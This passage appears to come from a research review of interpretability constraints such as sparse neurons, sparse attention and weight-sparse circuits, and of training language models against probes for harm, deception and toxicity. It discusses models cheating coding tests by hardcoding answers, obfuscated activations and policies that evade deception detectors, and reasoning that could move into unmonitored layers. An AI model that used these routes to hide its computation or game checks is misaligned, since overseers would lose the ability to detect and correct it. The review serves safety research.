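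They inferred the rest, mainly because performance recovered when they added the LayerNorm. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but they had originally added the LayerNorm to help training, and it may have done that too. They report no test in which they deleted the small activations and measured how much the predictions worsened, so we don't know how much the model relies on the hidden features. If the suspicion is right, SoLU is a case of re-encoding within the same MLP.

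### Limiting one component more strictly

A hard limit on the number of active neurons prevents this workaround. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on their activations, so there are no small activations left to rescale.

They scored neurons by having a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, where 0.5 is chance. Neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605, and those in an equally wide ordinary model scored 0.667. The sparse model needed MLPs eight times as wide to match the first of these on loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss across 35 small models as

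$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the relative width of the MLPs and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Under this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires MLPs about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. It's a modest cost, but nobody knows whether it stays modest in large models.

The same team also tested superposition more directly by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each ordinary neuron's association with the sparse layer. One ordinary neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated patterns. At least in this small model, squeezing many readable neurons into fewer produced the kind of mixture that the superposition hypothesis predicts.

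Attention remained unconstrained and might do more of the computation in the sparse model. When Korznikov and colleagues switched off all but 11 MLP neurons for the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", "eat" kept 95% of its original probability, but they left attention running. A short list of neurons can therefore look like a nearly complete explanation even if attention does much of the computation. The 35 models share a random seed and the same order of training data, and some have no limit on active neurons. Deleting attention blocks in matched pairs of models with and without the limit would therefore show whether attention became more important and at which depths.

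#### Sparse attention with free MLPs

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did the opposite and constrained attention. They added a gate to each connection between two tokens and trained existing models to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss $\text{CE}$ below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[|A_\ell|] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \leq \tau$$

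Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its attention connections, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, with a similarly small rise in loss. Particular tasks also needed fewer components, with up to four times fewer attention heads.

Draye and colleagues take this as a sign that much of attention's computation is redundant. That seems likely, but in GPT-2 they retrained all the weights, so the MLPs could have taken over some of that computation. The penalty also has no separate limit for each layer, so training could have concentrated attention in certain layers. The reported percentages are averages over heads and can't rule out either possibility.

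### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained nearly the whole network. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

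Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the stream's vector), which makes it harder to spread a concept over many channels. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where they measured them.

#### Finding and checking a circuit

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that can do a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the residual stream. Training rewarded good answers and penalised the number of parts left on.

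To test whether a circuit was sufficient, Gao and colleagues held every part of the model outside it at its average value over the training data, a method called *mean ablation*, and required the circuit to reach a set level of performance. They then removed only the circuit, which badly damaged performance and showed that the circuit was also necessary. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction loss.

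The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP detect an opening quotation mark and record its type. An attention head in layer 10 later finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text. An auditor who looked only around layer 10 would see the type being copied but miss the earlier step in the first MLP that identified it.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. I trust this result more than circuit size, because the circuit let them correctly predict how the full model would fail.

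#### The cost of sparsity throughout the network

With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still called this a challenge in November 2026.

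Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros break up. Gao and colleagues think better software could help, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

### Do the small circuits describe the full model?

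A circuit can pass both ablation tests and still work differently from the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then looked for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, writing "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 parts was enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

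In another test, the full model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori had extracted the circuits using only pairs of opposite genders. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct answer an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits failed almost completely. They had apparently learned to pick the gender opposite to the second person's, which the full model can't have been relying on.

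Normalisation was again part of the problem. Switching off most of the network causes the same rescaling of the residual stream that explains part of self-repair, so a few parts that each contribute weakly to the right answer can look sufficient. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Drori switched parts off by setting them to zero, and says that replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. These findings are about the method for extracting circuits and don't settle whether the sparse models themselves are easier to understand.

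In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one MLP weight at a time instead of extracting circuits. They asked a language model to write a rule for when each weight mattered, then tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model.

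The advantage over dense models is clear, but the test still found no reliable rule for most nonzero weights. Some of these weights probably have a simple meaning that the test missed because its rules could refer only to specific tokens in the text. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Which parts stay free?

| Design | Constrained at every layer | Left free | Evidence about the free parts |
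|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | How MLP neurons share activity | Attention, and the rescaling after SoLU | Informal check of rescaled activations; none for attention |
| Eight active neurons per MLP | Number of active MLP neurons | Attention | No measure of its share of the work |
| Sparse attention | Connections between tokens | MLPs | Smaller task circuits; no measure of a shift to MLPs |
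| Weight-sparse transformer | Number of nonzero weights | A table of token pairs; the sizes of weights and activations | The table improves prediction; no measure of its share |

Gao and colleagues deliberately moved some work into a component free of the sparsity constraint. They gave the model a dense table that scores each possible next token using only the current one, so the sparse weights would not have to memorise common token pairs. The table improves prediction, but it can't compute a decision to deceive, because its only input is a single token. Drori's sparse model has a free component with access to much more information, a dense output layer that takes the final residual stream as input. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim credit this design with better performance for its level of sparsity, but they tested only MLP weights.

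The size of an activation can also carry information beyond whether the channel is active. In the bracket circuit, the strength of a single channel's activation varies with nesting depth. Gao and colleagues tried restricting activations to two values, and this often worked, but not for every task. An auditor who knows only that a channel is active could therefore miss part of what it represents, much as information can leak unnoticed through Steerling-8B's labelled concepts.

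The performance lost under a constraint offers a clue about where the constraint has gaps. SoLU hurt performance considerably until the researchers added a step that could let the hidden features through, and then the loss almost disappeared. Sparse attention also hurt performance very little, which could mean that the removed connections were redundant or that unconstrained components took over their function. Either explanation fits a small loss, so a developer shouldn't treat one as proof that the model has become simpler.

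#### Did anything move to another depth?

None of this work shows computation moving to a different layer. The readable SoLU neurons dealt with word fragments in early layers, abstract topics in the middle and next tokens near the end. Lad and colleagues found roughly the same order in ordinary models, but it is too coarse to reveal a move of a few layers. In the weight-sparse models, every matrix keeps the same proportion of nonzero weights, so no layer can gain connections while another loses them. Some layers could still do more of the computation than they would in a dense model.

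Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, provide the closest comparison. They trained dense and sparse versions of an eight-layer transformer to choose the next step in short formal proofs. The connections in the circuits of the dense model and a 75% sparse one overlapped little, sometimes close to chance. The ten highest-ranked attention heads overlapped heavily, but this overlap fell sharply once the researchers broke ties at random.

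An auditor could thus reach opposite conclusions about whether two models use the same circuit. Even low overlap wouldn't show that computation had moved, because two dense models trained from different random seeds might also have different circuits. Sheng and Fu trained three versions at each level of sparsity, which would give a suitable baseline for this variation. The auditor would then have to check whether the sparse circuits are consistently at different depths from the dense ones.

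### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Because sparse models are so expensive, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention block and MLP. They also ran hybrids in which one model starts the calculation and the other finishes it. For hybrids that start in the dense model, the loss is

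$$\mathcal{L}_{d \to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\; S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big)$$

Here $h_i^d$ is the dense model's residual stream at point $i$, $f_i$ translates it, and $S_i$ is the sparse model from that point on. The KL term measures how far the hybrid's prediction is from the dense model's prediction, $y^d$.

In one test with four-layer models, the researchers switched the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated changes therefore affect the dense model's answers, but the two models could still compute those answers in different ways.

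Bridges could help in studying which layers carry out a computation, because they match the sparse and dense models at every layer. If the sparse model did an important step much later than the dense model, the hybrids would tend to repeat or skip it. The dense model has no transparency constraint, so this training puts no pressure on it to move or obscure its computation.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on a narrow set of cases, such as deception or goal-seeking. When leogao (2025) announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals behind important decisions, which presumably need far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Drori's nonsense task is another reason to be cautious about any small circuit found for deception. Researchers would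 need to show that the circuit predicts when the full model deceives, including in situations they hadn't used to find it.

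## Training against internal detectors of harm and deception

Concept modules and sparse networks make a model's computation easier to read without targeting any particular behaviour. A penalty from a detector of harm or lying targets those behaviours directly. Researchers disagree about whether training against such a detector makes a model safer or only makes its bad behaviour harder to see.

### An old dispute about transparency tools

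One early sceptic described training as a game between a deceptive model and an overseer trying to catch it. The overseer can't understand raw weights, so a transparency tool $T$ turns the model $m$ into a simpler description $T(m)$, which is all the overseer judges. A description short enough to be useful has to leave things out. If the model is smarter than the tool, the deceptive part may be among them, and then the overseer's intelligence doesn't help. A tool good enough to prevent this would already be a deception detector, so the overseer would be unnecessary. The sceptic therefore preferred to train a single detector directly on the model, but conceded that this is impossible if the overseer is a person.

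The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that developers should use the tools earlier. He agreed that there is little hope once a model is actively plotting to fool them, but argued that using them throughout training could keep the model from reaching that point. The tools would then only have to work on the versions of the model that arise during training, including early ones that aren't yet trying to hide anything. For example, a model that deceives its trainers for a later benefit must first care about what happens after the current task. A developer who detects that change can intervene before any deception appears. This works best if deception develops gradually. The sceptic accepted much of the reply but thought the tools might still help with a fully trained deceptive model.

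Neither of them discussed layers, but a tool that reads only late layers causes problems for Hubinger's plan, because the first signs of deception may not be detectable in those layers.

Researchers and commentators still disagree about whether to train models against probes. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Many critics want to keep probes as an independent test, because a developer who trains on a probe can no longer use it to confirm that the bad behaviour is gone. Neel Nanda (2026) replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that nobody knows how much damage such training does, so researchers should find out. Training tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so a penalty can work if evading it is harder than learning the behaviour the developer wants. Nanda worried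 more about probes that researchers keep retraining than about frozen ones. An auditor could probably train a new probe after a model was trained against a frozen one, but repeated retraining might eventually leave nothing for any probe to detect.

### Harmfulness probes at layer 19

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares these two kinds of training. The researchers started with two 32-layer models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has little or no safety training, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose ability to refuse they had removed.

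They trained a linear probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. It gives each token a score $z(h) = w^\top h + b$, where a positive score means harmful. Then, in each of 50 training steps, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the researchers updated it to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

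where $T$ is the set of tokens in the answers. The first term reaches zero once every token scores $-1$ or lower. The second keeps the model's predictions on ordinary harmless conversations close to the original model's. Nothing in the loss rewards harmful answers, and nothing specifies what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

The researchers trained small add-on matrices in every layer. Free layers lie on both sides of layer 19, but the probe penalty can directly change only the earlier ones.

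They compared freezing the probe, continuing to train it after every step, and replacing it after every step with a new one trained from scratch. An earlier abstract with the same design, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, calls the third kind reinitialised probes. The table gives results for a single linear probe. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and rates how much usable help the model gave on 40 harmful test requests. The AUROC is for a new linear probe trained after the experiment, at whichever layer worked best.

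| Probe used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

All these models kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of general ability. Results were often better with 16 nonlinear probes, any one of which could flag a token. When the researchers continuously updated these probes, harmfulness fell to 0.01 in Mistral and 0.05 in Llama.

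#### Why the frozen probe failed

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models continued to give harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved in the same direction, across the probe's fixed boundary.

For example, suppose harmful answers score around 2 and harmless ones around $-2$. If training shifts the activations so that every score drops by 4, harmful answers now score around $-2$ and harmless ones around $-6$. The frozen probe classifies everything as harmless and the penalty disappears. But the gap between the two groups is still 4, so a new probe with its boundary at $-4$ separates them as well as before.

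This is the clearest sign of re-encoding in these studies. The old probe failed at layer 19, but an equally simple new probe could still find the same information there. The researchers didn't patch layer 19 to test whether the harmful answers depended on that information, so the demonstration is incomplete.

#### What the updated probes achieved

A probe that is updated during training tracks changes in the models' activations. Its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so a fixed shift in the activations could not keep the penalty low for long, and the models had to change what they wrote.

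Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the models trained with updated probes. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, Llama described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The low harmfulness scores therefore overstate how well the models learned to handle these requests.

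The signal probably stayed readable because the researchers updated the probe on a fixed set of answers from a dataset but penalised the model for answers it wrote itself. A model can avoid that penalty by writing harmless text while still recognising harm in other people's text. In another of Llama's "bomb" recipes, a newly trained probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the recipe was harmless.

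#### Did the harmful computation go away?

The new probes worked equally well on models that still gave harmful answers and on models that mostly didn't, so an auditor can't use their AUROC to tell which models improved. As with lies, a model can recognise harm in a text without being willing to write it.

The researchers also tried to remove refusal from the trained models by deleting directions in their activations, the method they had used to prepare Llama. The method raised the harmfulness of the standard, safety-trained Llama from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed that of the models trained with continuously updated probes by at most 0.07. Those models apparently avoid harmful answers by some means other than ordinary refusal.

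They then fine-tuned the Llama versions on 400 harmless conversations. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one probe-trained version and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another, while the standard Llama stayed at about 0.12. So whatever produced the harmful answers must have survived in the probe-trained models' weights, even though those models had stopped giving such answers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training was a small change that further training easily overrides.

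The researchers also trained new probes at every layer after every step. Harm stayed readable at nearly every layer, but some later layers became harder to read when they retrained the probe from scratch each time. This decline is a small sign of the damage Nanda expected, though the test lasted only 50 steps.

These probes can't show whether anything moved to earlier layers. Harm seems to have been readable in most layers all along, so a step that moved would not necessarily produce a new signal. It is not known which layers still produce harmful answers, or now prevent them.

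### A deception penalty on layers 20 to 35

The second experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* comes closest of these safety studies to a late-layer constraint. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, against deception probes at layers 20 to 35, leaving roughly the first half of the network and the last few layers free. The examples of deception came from prompts that told a model to lie.

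They tested the result on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that asks a model for its belief and then pressures it to contradict that belief. Before training, the model stayed consistent with its belief 47% of the time. Training against one continuously updated probe per layer raised this to 63%, and training against a set of linear probes at each layer raised it to 75%. The original model agreed to write an article arguing that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, complete with invented whistleblowers, but a version trained against the probes objected that the animal was real.

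The improvement looks genuine because this experiment, unlike the harm one, didn't produce broken text. But it was uneven across categories. With one probe per layer, the honesty rate rose from 17% to 50% on requests for disinformation and stayed at 60% on questions about statistics. Each category has only a few prompts, so these differences are rough.

After training, a new linear probe could still detect instructed lies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But that figure comes from the best layer in the network, so it could have been just as high if the signal had disappeared from layers 20 to 35 and stayed readable at layer 10. A probe trained on instructed lies was much worse at detecting lies on MASK itself, with an AUROC of 0.73 before training and about 0.7 afterwards.

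The penalty sent a training signal to every layer up to 35, so it could have changed how the first 19 layers work, but whether it did is unknown. The trained models still contradicted themselves on the remaining 25 to 37% of prompts, which would be the most useful cases to check for relocation.

### Toxicity probes at layer 20

How researchers use a detector's score in training may matter as much as whether they update the detector. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two methods using Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The model replied to toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier checked its replies for toxicity. Wehner and Fritz trained probes at every layer and chose layer 20, where toxicity was easiest to detect.

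The first method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe chose the least and most toxic as the pair. The probe only sorted the replies, so no training signal passed through it to the activations. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also trained a model on pairs that the text classifier chose.

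| How the pairs were chosen | Toxic replies | Training probe's AUC | New probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |

The starting model's replies were toxic 23% of the time, so all three versions improved. Surprisingly, the model not trained against a probe became the hardest to read. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score helps preserve the features the probe relies on. This is possible, but they ran each version only once and describe their results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

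For the second method, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the comments, the second penalises activations that the probe scores as toxic, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As in the harm study, the training signal passes through the probe, but here the first term also trains the model to reproduce toxic text.

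The penalty hardly limited the rise in toxicity. Fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.974 without the penalty and 0.942 with it, while a new probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order, much like the shift that defeated the frozen harm probe.

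The small drop and recovery are consistent with mild re-encoding at layer 20. But Wehner and Fritz trained and tested only at that layer, so we can't tell whether the computation moved to other layers. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether DPO removed toxic processing or only kept it out of the replies.

### A coding task that rewards cheating

The harm and honesty experiments penalised bad behaviour without rewarding it, so the models lost no reward by giving it up. Models should face more pressure to hide a computation when it also earns a reward. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) created this conflict between reward and penalty with a programming task in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

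They gave models a short programming problem and one test that the program had to pass. A model can cheat by hardcoding the expected answer. If the test expects 28, for example, a program that always returns 28 will pass, although it fails on other inputs. The researchers kept further tests hidden to detect this. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score has the form

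$$R = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha\, p_{\text{deception}} - \beta\, \text{KL}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards passing the visible test, $p_{\text{deception}}$ is a probe's estimate that the answer is deceptive, and KL measures how far the model has drifted from the original. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the probe on true and false statements from conversations, not on this task. They followed each statement with a question about whether it was truthful, and trained the probe on the activations at the model's answer, "Yes". This makes the experiment more realistic, because a developer usually won't know in advance what kind of deception a task will encourage.

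#### Four possible outcomes

The researchers ran a detector on the trained model, and also on the original model as it read the trained model's answers. Comparing the two results helps distinguish a change in the text from a change in the model's activations.

| Outcome | Is the answer deceptive? | Detector on the trained model | Detector on the original model reading the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
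| Honest | No | Doesn't flag it | Doesn't flag it |
| Blatant deception | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Misses it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |

With an *obfuscated policy*, the model's writing has changed so that the cheating looks acceptable, usually because the model justifies it. With *obfuscated activations*, the same text would still set off the detector in the original model, but not in the trained one. Obfuscated activations could result from re-encoding, relocation, or a change in what the model treats as deceptive.

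#### Detector drift without a penalty

Obfuscated activations appeared whether or not the researchers used a detector penalty. They attributed this to *representation drift*, a change in the activations that occurs as a side effect of reinforcement learning. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a newsletter from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the drift as a change of opinion, in which models that learn to cheat come to treat hardcoding as honest. A dishonesty detector would then stop responding even though the model had no reason to hide anything from it.

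This makes audits much harder. Suppose a developer trains a model under a transparency constraint and finds that an old deception probe no longer works at the constrained layer. The constraint may have broken the probe, or the same training might have broken it even without the constraint. To find out which, the developer again needs a twin model trained without the constraint.

#### Why the penalty changed the text

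According to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the penalty itself encouraged only obfuscated policies, and the researchers give a theoretical argument that this is what one should expect from policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning. The basic reason is visible in the derivative of the average score. If $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the answer $y$, then

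$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R\big]$$

The first term improves the score by making high-scoring answers more likely. The second improves it by changing how the model processes an answer it would have written anyway, which could lower the probe's reading. Policy-gradient training treats the probe's reading as a fixed number and omits the second term, so it does not directly train the model to change the activations behind an unchanged answer.

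The same reasoning should apply to relocation. If a model writes the same program but its decision to cheat moves from layer 25 to layer 10, only the omitted term would reward the move, though drift could still cause it. When the training signal passes through the probe, as it did in the harm and honesty experiments, the penalty can directly reward a change in the activations.

#### What produced honest models

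Models tended to stay honest when the penalties for being flagged by the detector and for drifting from the original model were both strong. In their presentation, Taufeeque and colleagues report that models trained with a KL weight of 0.1 were reliably honest and performed about as well as models trained without an incentive to hardcode. The conference abstract also calls the result reliable, but the summary of *The Obfuscation Atlas* on FAR.AI's website claims only that such settings "can" yield honest models.

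This gives some support to Hubinger's side of the old dispute. The penalty was in place from the start of reinforcement learning, before the models had learned to cheat, and under the right settings they didn't learn to. But these models weren't plotting against their overseers, and the researchers warn that developers still need proper validation to rule out an obfuscated policy.

Training with a weak detector can make deception worse. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a lie detector decided who would judge each answer. Answers it flagged went to a careful judge who preferred the truth, and the rest went to an inexpensive judge designed to prefer deceptive answers. The trained models were overwhelmingly honest when the detector caught most lies, but more than 80% of their answers were deceptive when it missed many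 of them.

Judged by behaviour alone, training removed the cheating from the honest models in the coding task. For the models that kept cheating, it is not known which layers carry out the computation behind it.

### Did anything move into earlier layers?

In one experiment on evading monitors, training against a monitor at a single layer also lowered detection at other layers. In another, a variable in a toy network became hard to read at the penalised layer but was readable again later in the network.

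The first result shows that readability fell at more than one layer. Showing that computation moved into earlier layers would require evidence that an earlier layer had taken over a step, and a weaker reading there isn't such evidence. A single change low in the network could also weaken the readings at many layers above it.

The second result is evidence against relocation. The variable reappeared above the penalised layer, so information about it must have passed through that layer in a form that the probe couldn't read. Such re-encoding would be a problem even for an auditor who knew exactly which layer to inspect.

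No published study appears to have tested whether safety-relevant computation moves into earlier layers when only the late layers are under a transparency constraint. The honesty experiment on Qwen3-14B used nearly this constraint but did not include a test for such movement.

#### A penalty on the final layer

The closest match in form has nothing to do with transparency. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, studied the sharp change that many language models make to the residual stream in the final layer. They measured the change at layer $\ell$ as

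$$\Psi_\ell = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)\big)$$

The measure is 0 if the layer leaves the stream's direction unchanged, 0.5 if it turns the stream by a right angle, and 1 if it reverses it. In the open models tested, the middle layers turned the stream only slightly and the last layer turned it much more. The jump grew during training in the Pythia and OLMo models.

Shibata and colleagues wanted the middle layers to contribute more, so they considered penalising $\Psi$ at the final layer. They report that penalising that layer alone shifts the jump to the layer before it. This is evidence that penalising a late layer during pretraining can shift something into an earlier, unpenalised layer.

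It is less clear how far this result applies to deception. Any model has to turn its internal state into a prediction, so if the last layer can't make the change, another layer must. But a model doesn't have to deceive, and under a penalty it might stop deceiving. $\Psi$ also measures how much the stream turns, not what the layer computes. Finally, the jump moved by one layer, much less than the distance from the second half of a network to the first.

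To prevent the shift, Shibata and colleagues penalised every layer and gave later ones more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \Psi_\ell, \qquad w = \text{softmax}(\alpha \cdot (1, 2, \dots, L))$$

In a four-layer model with $\alpha = 1$, the weights would be about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Models with 170 million to 3.4 billion parameters performed better on standard tasks with this penalty than without it. A transparency constraint could also weaken gradually toward the earlier layers, so that a model would gain little by moving a step of its computation just below the boundary. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would require tools that can read the earlier layers too.

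#### Late changes that depend on early ones

A change that seems to sit in the late layers may still rely on computation in earlier ones. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests fine-tuned models by running their late layers twice, once on the state produced by their own early layers and once on the state produced by the original model's early layers. If the new behaviour appears only in the first case, the late layers must depend on changes in the early layers. The study found that models can learn identical answers with different amounts of this dependence, and the difference appeared in all three training runs on both base models.

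Two models trained against the same deception probe could therefore be equally honest, or equally dishonest, and still divide the computation differently among their layers. So we can't tell from the MASK scores in the Qwen3-14B experiment whether the first 19 layers took on a new role. Running the trained model's upper layers on the original model's early-layer state would at least show whether those upper layers depend on changes in the layers below the constraint.

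## How much unseen reasoning the free layers could hold

A decision can move into the free layers only if those layers can compute it. Layers run one after another, so a computation with many dependent steps needs many layers, however wide each one is. *Opaque serial depth* measures this capacity as the length of the longest chain of dependent computing steps that passes through no readable point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* to study chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as text before it answers. The definition also works for readable layers inside a network.

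### Counting steps on a graph

Measuring opaque serial depth starts with a graph of everything the model computes. Each node is a simple operation, and each arrow carries a number from one operation to the next. Someone then marks the nodes they consider readable, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens in the prompt and the tokens the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable node to another with no readable node in between.

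Different graphs can compute the same function, and a clumsy graph would make a model look deeper than it is. The definition therefore uses the shallowest one:

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\; \min_{C}\; \max_{P \in C}\; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $u$ is a readable node, $C$ is a graph that computes $u$ from the readable nodes before it, and $P$ is a path through $C$. $C$ can't be enormously larger than the model, because a giant lookup table could otherwise replace a long computation with a short path.

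Adding two numbers, multiplying them or applying a function to one number counts as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps (multiply, then apply the activation function). The second takes four, because it also adds four products, and the output takes three, so the network's depth is at most 9.

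Finding the shallowest graph for a real model is probably intractable, so researchers count the steps in a graph they know to be correct, which gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for the Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each one accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
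| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

That is about 170 to 190 steps per layer, so within one model family the number of layers is a reasonable guide to the number of steps. The length of the text has little effect on the count. Doubling it adds only 8 steps for the smallest model, because attention can combine many tokens in parallel.

Changing the architecture matters much more. Some experimental models feed their final hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If nobody can read those states, 1,000 rounds give the model 1,000 times the unseen depth of a single pass.

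### Who decides what is readable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which nodes to mark as readable, but they suggest two ways to judge: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's contents, and what training optimised the node to do. Tokens do better on the second test than the residual stream, because models learn to produce tokens by imitating human text, while nothing in ordinary training pushes the residual stream to resemble language.

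*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaced this judgement with a fixed standard. A node counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. The standard also rules out later training that adds new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or blends of several tokens, or that turns the tokens into a code for some other kind of data.

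This standard depends on where a node's contents come from, so a developer can apply it before training starts. But it still counts a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback because they want to flag risky architectures early, and they recommend separate tests of whether the text stays informative.

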